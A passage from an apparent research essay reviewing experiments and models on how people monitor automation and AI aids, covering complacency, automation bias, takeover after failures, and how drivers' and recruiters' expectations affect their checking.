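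This drop in effort can make the team perform worse than the worker would alone. Suppose the AI has the final say and the employer likes the worker's favourite project as much as the AI's choice. If the AI succeeds with probability E, the chance of finding a good project is E + (1 − E)². This is 100% with no AI, 75% with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 84% with one that succeeds 80% of the time. However, this simple version assumes that a worker without an AI always succeeds, so no AI could improve on the unaided baseline. It shows that harm is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. Athey and colleagues also proved that the employer always benefits from a better AI if the worker's effort doesn't respond too strongly to the AI's quality.

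The worker in this model, like a person monitoring an AI, chooses how hard to work before knowing whether the AI will succeed. When the AI defers a case to a reviewer, the reviewer's effort is less likely to be wasted, so the model gives more reason to worry about monitoring than about deferral.

If people do worse because checking seems like a waste of effort, they should improve as soon as they have more to gain from catching errors, even without rest or practice. Dell'Acqua tested how AI quality affects effort in an experiment with recruiters. Paying people to make more effort may be expensive, though. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people working grows without limit as the AI improves. If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, care can improve only one answer in a hundred instead of one in ten, so an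 accuracy bonus has to be ten times as large to give people the same reason to take care.

### Expecting the machine to cope

Athey and colleagues' model assumes that the worker knows exactly how good the AI is, but real workers may overestimate it. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) modelled a worker who divides limited effort among projects according to how good they think the AI is. A better AI always increases total output if the worker judges it accurately, but if they overrate it, a better AI can reduce output over some range because the worker withdraws more effort than the improvement makes up for.

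Expecting autonomy can make people look less often, and it can also change what they think will happen next. A driver who is alert, well practised and aware of a stopped truck ahead may still hit it because they expect the car to brake. At 108 km/h, the car travels 30 metres for each second the driver waits to see whether it will brake.

Expectations also affect whom people hold responsible. Someone who thinks the machine is in charge may notice a problem but assume it isn't their job to deal with it. Bainbridge warned that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, or they will have the same trouble as a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

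The three-group experiment proposed earlier would isolate the effect of expectations, and eye-tracking could help explain it. If people who expect autonomy look at the road less, they may miss the hazard. If they look just as much but brake later, they are probably waiting for the car to act. Outside the laboratory, expectations will be harder to separate from the other explanations, because a driver who thinks watching is pointless is also more likely to daydream.

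| Explanation | When performance should be worst | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Late in a long watch | A break or a fresh monitor |
| Rare failures | When failures are very uncommon | More frequent failures |
| Lost awareness | Just after a takeover | Time to look around |
| Lost skill | After a long time without practice, even with the machine off | Practice |
| Shared errors | On cases that unaided people also get wrong | A check that uses different information |
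| Wasted effort | When the machine is good and the person gains little by catching errors | Better rewards, or giving the person the final say |
| Expectation of autonomy | When people think the machine needs no help, even if they are watching | Accurate beliefs about what the machine can't do |

### Whether it is a mistake to check less

Calling someone complacent assumes that they should have checked more. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected in 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of a badly designed system. People with other work to do can't watch everything, and checking a reliable machine less often may be sensible. Even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To establish complacency, researchers have to compare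 the person's checking with what would have been best.

A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. That is also when it makes most sense to check a reliable machine less. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs self-control, including the ability to stay attentive, both to be effective and to be morally responsible. If supervising a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the overseer doesn't have that control.

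The more reliable a machine is, the less often it is worth checking. Suppose a check costs €1 of a worker's time, the machine fails once every 50 hours on average, and a failure costs €100 for every hour it goes unnoticed. The best interval between checks is roughly √(2c/(λk)), where c is the cost of a check, λ is the number of failures per hour and k is the hourly cost of an unnoticed failure. Here, that is one hour. If the machine becomes 100 times as reliable, the best interval is ten hours, and failures go unnoticed for five hours on average. A manager who saw only that delay might wrongly call the worker complacent.

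One can reply to Moray and Inagaki with the same formula. If an unnoticed failure also does 100 times as much harm, the worker should go back to checking every hour. Someone supervising a machine that almost never fails may therefore be checking too little if its failures can kill people.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people's checking with an ideal in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently, but their efficiency improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

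Even people who want to check the right amount may not know how often the machine fails. A driver who has gone 1,000 hours without a failure has some reason to trust the car. But if a car fails once every 333 hours on average, about one driver in 20 will still see no failures in 1,000 hours.

People's accounts suggest that they sometimes check AI output less on purpose and sometimes without noticing. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. But some had stopped checking properly without realising it. One recalled that the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it".

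A choice that makes sense for the person doing the checking can still be bad for others. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a doctor deciding whom to treat. Treatment is worth 3 units to each of the 10% of patients who are severely ill and 1 unit to each of the 30% at low risk, but it harms the other 60% by 3 units each. Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding, and the average benefit is 0.36 units per patient. With an AI that identifies severe cases perfectly, the doctor treats those patients and stops investigating the rest, because further tests are no longer worth the effort. The low-risk patients who would have benefited go untreated, and the average benefit falls to 0.30, about 18% lower.

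The doctor is better off because they value the effort saved more than the benefit lost. The doctor is also right about what the AI can do, so correcting an expectation of autonomy wouldn't help these patients.

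## Laboratory experiments on monitoring, and pooled results

Psychologists have mostly studied monitoring on simple flight simulators, where they can make a computer fail at chosen times and count how often people notice. Some of these experiments compare people who monitor the computer with people who do the task by hand. Others compare monitors only with each other, which can show what makes monitoring harder but not whether people would have done better without the computer.

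### A computer that fails at a constant rate

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. They had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in more detail what appears to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments, which had 24 adults.

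These participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four gauges, which malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. When the computer detected a malfunction, a red light came on and it fixed the problem within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a button.

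For some participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for half of this group and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For the remaining participants, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

The two groups did about equally well for the first ten minutes. After 40 minutes, though, people whose computer varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose computer had constant reliability were still catching few. Both groups had caught malfunctions well when they practised by hand, so the difference probably didn't come from ability.

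The researchers had predicted this pattern from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. People form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and they hold that view more firmly if the device keeps behaving the same way. A computer that performs well for ten minutes and poorly for the next ten gives them reason to keep an open mind.

When the computer's reliability stayed constant, the researchers were surprised to find that its level made no significant difference. People supervised a computer that missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes no better than one that missed two. This counts against the rarity of failures as the main explanation, because people should find it easier to stay ready for more frequent failures. But the sample was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

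In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. People who also had to steer and manage fuel did worse. But the experimenters had told them to focus on those two tasks because the computer would handle the gauges, although they added that it needed supervision. Some of the neglect may therefore have come from following instructions.

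For the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped catching malfunctions altogether. People who were used to constant reliability improved, but they still did worse than the others. The neglect was less lasting in the flight simulation mentioned earlier, where monitoring improved with time.

These results don't show that the monitors did worse than they would have without the computer, because no group did all three tasks by hand for the whole two hours. Poor monitoring could also have affected overall results very differently with the two computers. If the computer catches 14 of 16 malfunctions and the monitor catches one of the other two, together they catch 94%. If the computer catches 9 and the monitor catches half of the other seven, together they catch only 78%, which someone working by hand might well beat.

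### The same task with and without an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made the missing comparison by having some people do a simulated flight task with a computer that watched for events and recommended responses, and others do the same task without it. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment.

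Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half relied on the map and gauges alone, while the other half also had an aid that announced each event and told them what to do.

The flights contained 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of them, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could make both kinds of mistake, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

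| Events | Average number right, with the aid | Average number right, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, but the group averages imply 59%.) The aided students also usually followed the aid's wrong instructions, even though the instruments contradicted them.

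But the aid helped with the ordinary events, which were much more common. Compared with the unaided students, the aided students gave about 11 more right responses on those events, about two fewer on the unannounced events and about four fewer when the aid's instructions were wrong, so they finished five ahead overall. This is the clearest laboratory test of the claim that people do worse with an aid than without it, and it supports the critics only on the events where the aid failed.

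According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is accurate for the failures but misleading about the whole task. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) likewise treated the gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

The scoring makes the table slightly harder to interpret. Any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button, whereas an ordinary event required the right response. This may be why unaided students scored 97% on the unannounced events but only 82% on the ordinary ones. The rule was the same for both groups, so it doesn't explain why the aided students did so much worse. The unaided group's 6.0 on the wrong instructions, which follows from the other averages, is also partly artificial. These students seem to have received credit for all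 six events because they had no bad advice to follow.

The total counts every event equally, but events in real work are rarely equally important. If each event that the aid got wrong mattered 1.8 times as much as an ordinary one, the two groups would tie. If it mattered more than that, having the aid would do harm overall. In a cockpit, the events that a computer misses could easily be the more dangerous ones.

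The aid's value also depends on how often it fails. It was wrong on 12% of events. If the students had still gained as much each time it was right and lost as much each time it was wrong, the aid would have stopped being worth having at a failure rate of about 20%. The true limit may be higher, because people would probably trust an aid less if it failed more often.

### Why the aided students missed so much

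The rarity of unannounced events might explain the gap. An unaided student had to notice all 100 events, while an aided student who waited for announcements had to notice only the six that the aid failed to announce. Checking the gauges was also more likely to be wasted effort when the aid usually announced events correctly. Fading attention can't explain the gap by itself, because both groups watched the same events for the same length of time.

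On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. People can evidently act as if a machine is reliable even when they say it isn't, so an expectation of autonomy can't explain these errors if it means a stated belief that the machine never needs help.

A looser kind of expectation fits the results better. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map missed more unannounced events and followed more wrong instructions. The correlations were 0.44 and 0.66 respectively, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining mistakes they already knew about.

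The aid didn't seem to make the job easier either. Both groups reported the same effort and difficulty. If the aided students saved attention by checking the gauges less, it didn't help them steer better than the unaided students.

Skitka found similar errors in a follow-up with 144 students, who all had the aid and worked alone or in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and about half missed at least one. The follow-up had no unaided group, so it couldn't repeat the comparison between people with and without the aid.

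### Taking over after a failure

In those experiments, the computer made single mistakes and kept working. When automation stops altogether, the person monitoring it also has to take over its work, and experimental results differ on how much worse people do that work after a few minutes out of practice.

In another experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants did three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, had a computer do one of them for ten minutes, and then went back to doing all three. They repeated this cycle four times. Those supervising the computer noticed only 25% to 50% of its small staged lapses, depending on the task. Reassuringly, they still did about as well after resuming control as they had before, and about as well as a group that never had automation.

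That is decent evidence that poor monitoring doesn't always lead to a poor takeover. But each group had only six people, and the handovers came at set times while everything was working. A driver who takes the wheel because the car misread the road also has to work out what went wrong.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment using a control task that kept changing. While the system worked, people did better when a computer carried out the actions. When it failed, those who had been carrying out the actions themselves recovered better.

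In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while the machine works but worsen it when the machine fails. They had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different *degrees of automation*. A system has a higher degree of automation if it recommends an action than if it only highlights relevant information, and a higher degree still if it carries out the action.

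The studies measured different things, such as the time to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each study from least to most automated, ranked them again by performance, and calculated how closely the two orders matched. A score of 1 would mean that performance always improved as automation increased, and −1 that it always got worse.

The average score for performance was 0.51 across 16 studies while the automation was working, and −0.34 across nine studies after it broke down. People with more automation also tended to be less aware of the situation, though four of the 11 studies that measured this found no effect and two found the opposite.

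In one of the pooled experiments, from 1995, people did a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies specialist knowledge to a problem). When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. This experiment had one of the strongest negative scores for recovery, at −0.84. The 1999 experiment scored almost zero, perhaps because recovery there depended more on which part of the job the computer did than on how much of it.

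The meta-analysis also suggests that recovery suffers most once the machine moves from presenting information to choosing what to do. The average recovery score was −0.90 among six studies that covered this shift, but the individual results imply that only two of the six measured recovery, so the average is not decisive.

Ranking makes different experiments comparable but discards the size of each effect, so a delay of half a second and a delay of half a minute can produce the same score. We therefore can't use the pooled results to judge whether the losses during failures outweigh the routine gains, as we can with Skitka's totals. The pooled results also include comparisons between more and less automation, where neither group worked by hand. They support the idea that using automation makes people perform worse when it fails, but they don't establish that people would have been better off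 without it.

### The dispute over nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with a computer system to help them. The experiment had one manual condition and three degrees of automation.

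Jamieson and Skraaning found that the crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction. Automation had no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures. They concluded that results from simple tasks may not apply to complex work.

In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the crews had faced the wrong kind of failure for testing the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice. The crews dealt with a faulty valve in the plant, while the computer helping them with procedures kept working. A working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve.

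This objection seems right to me for the question here, since a backup's job is to cover for the machine's own failures. The experiment is still useful for understanding a common situation, where something else breaks and the automation keeps running. Each crew also worked under several conditions, so a stuck valve was probably less surprising by the last one.

Wickens and colleagues also questioned how the study measured awareness. The crews had to judge which readings were important, but a trained operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They further objected that eight crews might be too few to detect a difference, and that the study couldn't reveal a trade-off between routine work and failures because it didn't measure routine performance. In their own ratings, the operators did report more problems with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation,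 which fits the lumberjack effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. In a separate response to another critic, they argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. If they are right, more laboratory studies of simple tasks won't reveal much about a control room, however consistent the results.

Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis had included few real operators in complex settings, and called its relevance there an open question. That is fair. The results from eight crews whose aid never failed don't rule out the lumberjack effect, but we can't estimate how large it would be in a power plant from studies of mostly inexperienced people.

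### Two comparisons that point in opposite directions

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled a broader set of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

Both results can be true of the same team, as in the earlier example of content reviewers and their software. In Skitka's experiment, too, the team's advantage was much larger over people alone than over the machine. Students with the aid got 88.7 events right, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Someone who simply obeyed the aid would have got 88. The aid helped the students a good deal, but their own judgement added less than one right response per 100 events to what the aid could have achieved alone. They corrected some of its mistakes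 but made almost as many of their own on events where it was right.

Only the comparison with people alone bears directly on the critics' claim, and the average result goes against that claim. But some arrangements can do harm even when the average effect is not harmful. Also, in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, an AI helped people make decisions, which is different from people watching a machine that acts by itself.

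Research on supervised driving is closer to monitoring, and its results vary enough that Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

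### From students to working operators

Of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts. The trade-off looked much the same whoever took part, but three studies of experts are too few to show that experience makes no difference.

Students are good participants for testing whether an aid changes what people notice. Experimenters can assign them to groups at random and give everyone the same events, which is hard to arrange on a real flight. But students haven't learned which situations an autopilot tends to handle badly, as a pilot might have, and they don't have years of manual skill to lose. An experiment with students could therefore overstate the harm to an expert who knows the machine's weak points, or understate the harm to one who has stopped practising.

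The sessions were also short. Skitka's students flew for about 67 minutes in total and Parasuraman's participants for two hours. That was enough time for people to come to rely on a computer whose reliability never changed, but far too little to show what happens when someone supervises the same machine every working day for years.

Staged failures are much more frequent than real ones. Skitka's aid made 12 mistakes in those 67 minutes, or about one every five and a half minutes. The car in the earlier example fails once every 333 hours, about 3,600 times less often. A student who catches the aid making a mistake has a reason to check its next announcement, but a driver may go for months without such a reminder. In this respect, laboratory experiments probably overstate how well people would monitor a very reliable machine.

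Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even if a computer caught between 99% and 100% of malfunctions. That is plausible, but they had tested only detection rates of 56% and 87.5%. Testing rarer failures takes many participants, because someone who sees one failure per session provides only one observation and is no longer naive about the machine afterwards.

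The low stakes have the opposite effect. In both simulators, a malfunctioning gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody noticed it. Participants who missed a malfunction saw no crash or injury, and could reasonably decide to give more of their attention to steering. Someone supervising a real aircraft has much more to lose by not watching the gauges.

For these reasons, I put more weight on the direction of the laboratory results than on their size. A monitor's 59% response rate in Skitka's simulator isn't an estimate of how often a driver will notice a car's mistake. The participants in both experiments also knew from the start that the computer would make mistakes, which is different from being told that a car can drive itself.

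## Experiments on what people expect of the automation

Telling people that a car can drive itself may change three things that are easy to confuse. People who expect autonomy believe the car will handle difficult moments without them. People who trust its accuracy believe it is usually right, but may still know they have to catch its mistakes. People who have seen it work well have some evidence for both beliefs, but only for the conditions they have seen.

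Surveys suggest that many people believe some cars can drive themselves but wouldn't trust a car to do so. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) cites a survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, in which only 12% of people said they would trust a vehicle to drive itself while they were in it. ITS Digest's *AAA* reports that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot and ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves. If both surveys reflect the same public, at least 28% of Americans expected this but wouldn't trust a vehicle to drive itself. Both surveys asked the general public, and owners of such cars may think differently.

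### One car with two names

Names seem to affect these beliefs. According to Singer and Jenness, Nees found in 2018 that consumers associated "Autopilot" with more automation than the names of rival systems. Teoh found in 2020 that people were also more likely to think it was safe to do other things while using a system called "Autopilot". But surveys can't show whether a name changes how people drive.

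Singer and Jenness tested this on a motorway in Maryland with 90 people who had never driven a car with partial automation. Everyone drove the same Cadillac, with its badges covered. One group learned to use the car's system under the name DriveAssist, and the other under the name AutonoDrive.

The groups' training materials differed in more than the system's name. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and showed a driver with her hands in her lap, near the wheel. The AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do and showed her smiling with her hands behind her head. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. Both versions were accurate and included all the important safety information.

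After the training, 88 of the 90 people knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Even so, the AutonoDrive materials led people to expect more of the car in an emergency. The researchers described eight possible collisions, including one with a deer walking towards the lane, and in all eight cases the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid the collision by itself.

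| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after driving that the system doesn't respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Share of time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Share of time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to take back the wheel | 6% | 23% |

The system allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so taking them off more often isn't in itself worse driving. The better test of performance came at the end of the outward journey, when the car handed back control without advance notice, beeping and flashing a red light on the steering wheel. The researchers had set four seconds as the limit for a safe response. The name made no statistically significant difference to how many people met that limit, but only 15 people missed it, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect. A researcher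 in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut short the longest delays.

An experiment for the American road safety regulator separated drivers' expectations from the car's real abilities. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, modified a car so that its steering could be set to high or low capability. They trained 96 drivers to expect one level or the other, and for some drivers the training didn't match the car. On public roads, drivers who expected more of the steering took their hands off the wheel more often, whichever version they had.

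Later, on a test track, the car either drifted out of its lane or came up behind a slow vehicle that another car had been hiding. Expectations had no effect on how quickly drivers responded. Several drivers in every group didn't brake for the slow vehicle and said they wanted to "see what the car would do". Even people trained to expect little waited, so the training can't have been the only reason. They may have been curious, or felt safe on a test track.

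Singer and Jenness report that Körber, Baseler and Bengler found a clearer effect in a driving simulator. Some drivers received introductory material designed to increase their trust in a Level 3 system, and others received material designed to lower it. Drivers in the high-trust group spent more time looking away from the road, responded more slowly when they had to take over in an emergency, and were more likely to crash.

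The results may differ because Körber and colleagues' drivers could look away for as long as they liked. The Cadillac tracked its drivers' eyes and warned them if they looked away for several seconds. Russell and colleagues told all their drivers to text and watch videos during parts of the test, which would have hidden much of any difference in how often people chose to look away. If expectations do harm mainly by leading people to look away from the road, the latter two experiments were poorly suited to detect it.

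### Drivers who waited for the car to act

Expectations may also matter when the driver is already looking at the hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each spent 30 minutes supervising a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle almost perfectly. The vehicle in front then swerved, revealing either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object from a bend several seconds earlier.

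The first 30 drivers got no reminders to watch the road and only brief instructions, which called the car "self-driving" but asked them to supervise it. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. The car they were driving braked by itself, so nobody crashed.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the object themselves, and Victor and colleagues gave them much more help. A warning appeared if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds at a time or too often overall. Sixteen read a manual that said they had to supervise the car. The remaining 60 had half an hour of training, which told them explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer to avoid them. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and received a reminder if they let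 go for more than five seconds.

Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. The warnings had kept their eyes on the road, and all but one were looking ahead throughout the last two seconds. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training but could let go. The crashes also can't be explained by the rubbish bag seeming harmless alone, because among the 60 trained drivers, eight of the 30 who met the bag hit it, and so did eight of the 30 who met the inflatable car.

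The drivers who crashed had trusted the car more. The researchers asked drivers afterwards to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they had trusted it to handle the situation. Those who crashed gave an average of 6.2, and the others gave 3.8. One driver said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop".

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video to time the same 76 drivers' reactions. They classed 46 drivers as having high trust and 26 as having low trust. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. The two groups first showed surprise at about the same time, typically seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But drivers with high trust typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for drivers with low trust. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in the time between the two.

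This timing suggests that the high-trust drivers noticed the problem but waited for the car to solve it. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act. But waiting may not fully explain the crashes. Within the high-trust group, drivers who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, though that difference could be due to chance. Most of those who crashed had also paid less attention to the road during the previous half hour.

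Pipkorn and colleagues warn that their results show only an association, because drivers rated their trust after the event. Drivers may have inferred their trust from what they did, so that those who had done nothing reported more of it than those who had swerved. But a crash would normally reduce trust, so the drivers who crashed may have trusted the car even more beforehand than they said afterwards.

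Victor and colleagues varied the instructions and reminders, not the expectation of autonomy. They may have encouraged that expectation in everyone by telling participants that the study's purpose was to evaluate their experiences "during autonomous driving". Fewer people might have waited on a real road, because a safety driver sat in the back and some of those who crashed said that hitting the object in a controlled test probably wouldn't have been dangerous.

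A comparison by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, described by Pipkorn and colleagues, gives better evidence that expectations cause delay. Some drivers used ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed, and others used adaptive cruise control, which also brakes for the vehicle in front. When that vehicle braked, the adaptive system failed without warning, so both groups had to brake themselves. Drivers with the adaptive system took longer to do so. Unlike the other drivers, they had reason to expect the car to brake. But they had probably also seen their system brake correctly before, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their beliefs from the effect of that experience.

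### What a good half-hour teaches

Victor and colleagues suspected that half an hour of faultless driving by the car had influenced drivers more than their training had. The drivers had heard that the car couldn't detect objects on the road, but then watched it do everything else well.

Half an hour is too short to reveal rare failures. Ordinary driving also gives hardly any evidence of how a car will handle emergencies, since a car that follows another vehicle perfectly can still fail to recognise a rubbish bag.

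People often infer that a system can do one thing because it can do another. In a simulator experiment by Itoh (2012), which Russell and colleagues review, adaptive cruise control could slow down behind a vehicle that was coming to a stop, but could not respond to one that had already stopped. Some drivers expected it to do both. Itoh suggested that they assumed it would recognise stationary vehicles because they had so often seen it cope with stopping ones.

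Singer and Jenness measured this effect by asking the same questions before and after the drive. Beforehand, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight bend if they had set the speed too high. Afterwards, 62% thought so. Their confidence also rose about five of the eight possible collisions, while the AutonoDrive group's didn't change significantly. The two groups became more alike mainly because the cautious DriveAssist drivers became overconfident.

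Watching someone else use the system may have a similar effect. Some of Singer and Jenness's participants learned from a booklet or a video, while others sat beside a researcher who drove hands-free on a motorway. Those who watched the researcher were the least likely to take back the wheel within four seconds, and this difference was statistically significant, unlike the effect of the name. They may have learned to trust the system by watching it work. But they were also less likely to know that it worked only on certain motorways, so they may instead have been less prepared for it to stop.

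Experience can correct people's beliefs about a system if they encounter its limits. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: an accurate one, one that left out its problems, or one that included problems it didn't have. According to Singer and Jenness's summary, the groups' beliefs became more accurate over three simulated drives, and the people who hadn't been told about the problems came to trust the system least. In a later study on real roads, 15 drivers tended to forget the limits they had heard about if they never encountered them.

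Seeing a failure doesn't guarantee that people will be ready for another. In one of Victor and colleagues' experiments, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the rubbish bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. When drivers didn't intervene, the car eventually steered back by itself, so those drivers may have learned that it could recover from its own mistakes.

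### Recruiters with a good AI and a better one

Trust in a machine is easier to study when researchers tell people how accurate it is. Bliss and Acton (2003) gave drivers in a simulator a collision alarm that was right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and told them the figure. As Russell and colleagues describe the results, drivers with the 50% alarm responded to it less often than those with the perfect alarm, but had fewer collisions. They checked their mirrors more deliberately before swerving, while drivers with the perfect alarm seemed to swerve more carelessly as time went on. Since the alarm's real reliability changed along with the stated figure, the experiment can't show which one affected the drivers.

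Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters has the same difficulty. He asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based on the applicants' mathematical ability. As HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* explains, some recruiters had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 99% of the time, and others had none. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was before they started.

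Dell'Acqua's model, like that of Athey and colleagues, predicts that people put in less effort as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua calls this risk "falling asleep at the wheel". Of 44 recommendations, an AI with 75% accuracy gets 11 wrong on average, and one with 85% accuracy gets between six and seven wrong. A recruiter who checks every application therefore does the same amount of work with the better AI but has about 40% fewer mistakes to find. Recruiters with the 75% AI did spend more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, and were less likely to follow the AI's advice automatically.

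Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the groups' accuracy from the regression results in Dell'Acqua's working paper, leaving out the 99% AI.

| Help available | AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The worse AI's advantage was only one percentage point, or less than half an application out of 44. The difference was clearer in a measure that also included how confident recruiters were in each decision, but even that was barely statistically significant. Collins doubts that it would appear again if the experiment were repeated, although he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

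Collins's main objection is that the recruiters should have left the decisions to the AI. Following the better AI would have given 85% accuracy, about ten percentage points more than any of these groups achieved. For this task he is right, and a company that gave its recruiters a worse AI to keep them alert would be making a mistake. The objection is weaker in ordinary hiring, where a recruiter may learn things in an interview that aren't in the AI's data. It also doesn't answer Dell'Acqua's question of whether people try less hard when they trust an AI more.

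But his phrase doesn't fully describe what happened. If the better AI really was 85% accurate on the 44 applications, recruiters who fell asleep and followed every recommendation would have scored 85%. They scored 74.4%, so they must have overruled it on at least five applications on average, and usually been wrong to do so. Less effort might have made their overruling more careless, but following the AI too readily can't explain why they did worse than it did.

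In Collins's figures, recruiters with the high-quality AI scored about two percentage points higher on simple accuracy than those with no AI. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that the recruiters with this AI made worse decisions, but the figures don't support it.

The experiment changed the recruiters' trust in the AI's accuracy, but it probably didn't make them think the AI was autonomous, because they had to decide on every application themselves. It also changed several things at once, since the description of the better AI said it performed "very well" instead of "well" and made "a few" mistakes instead of "some". Collins suspects that if recruiters responded to anything, it was this wording and not the difference between 75% and 85%. Giving recruiters the better AI with the more modest description would test this.

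### People who already like AI

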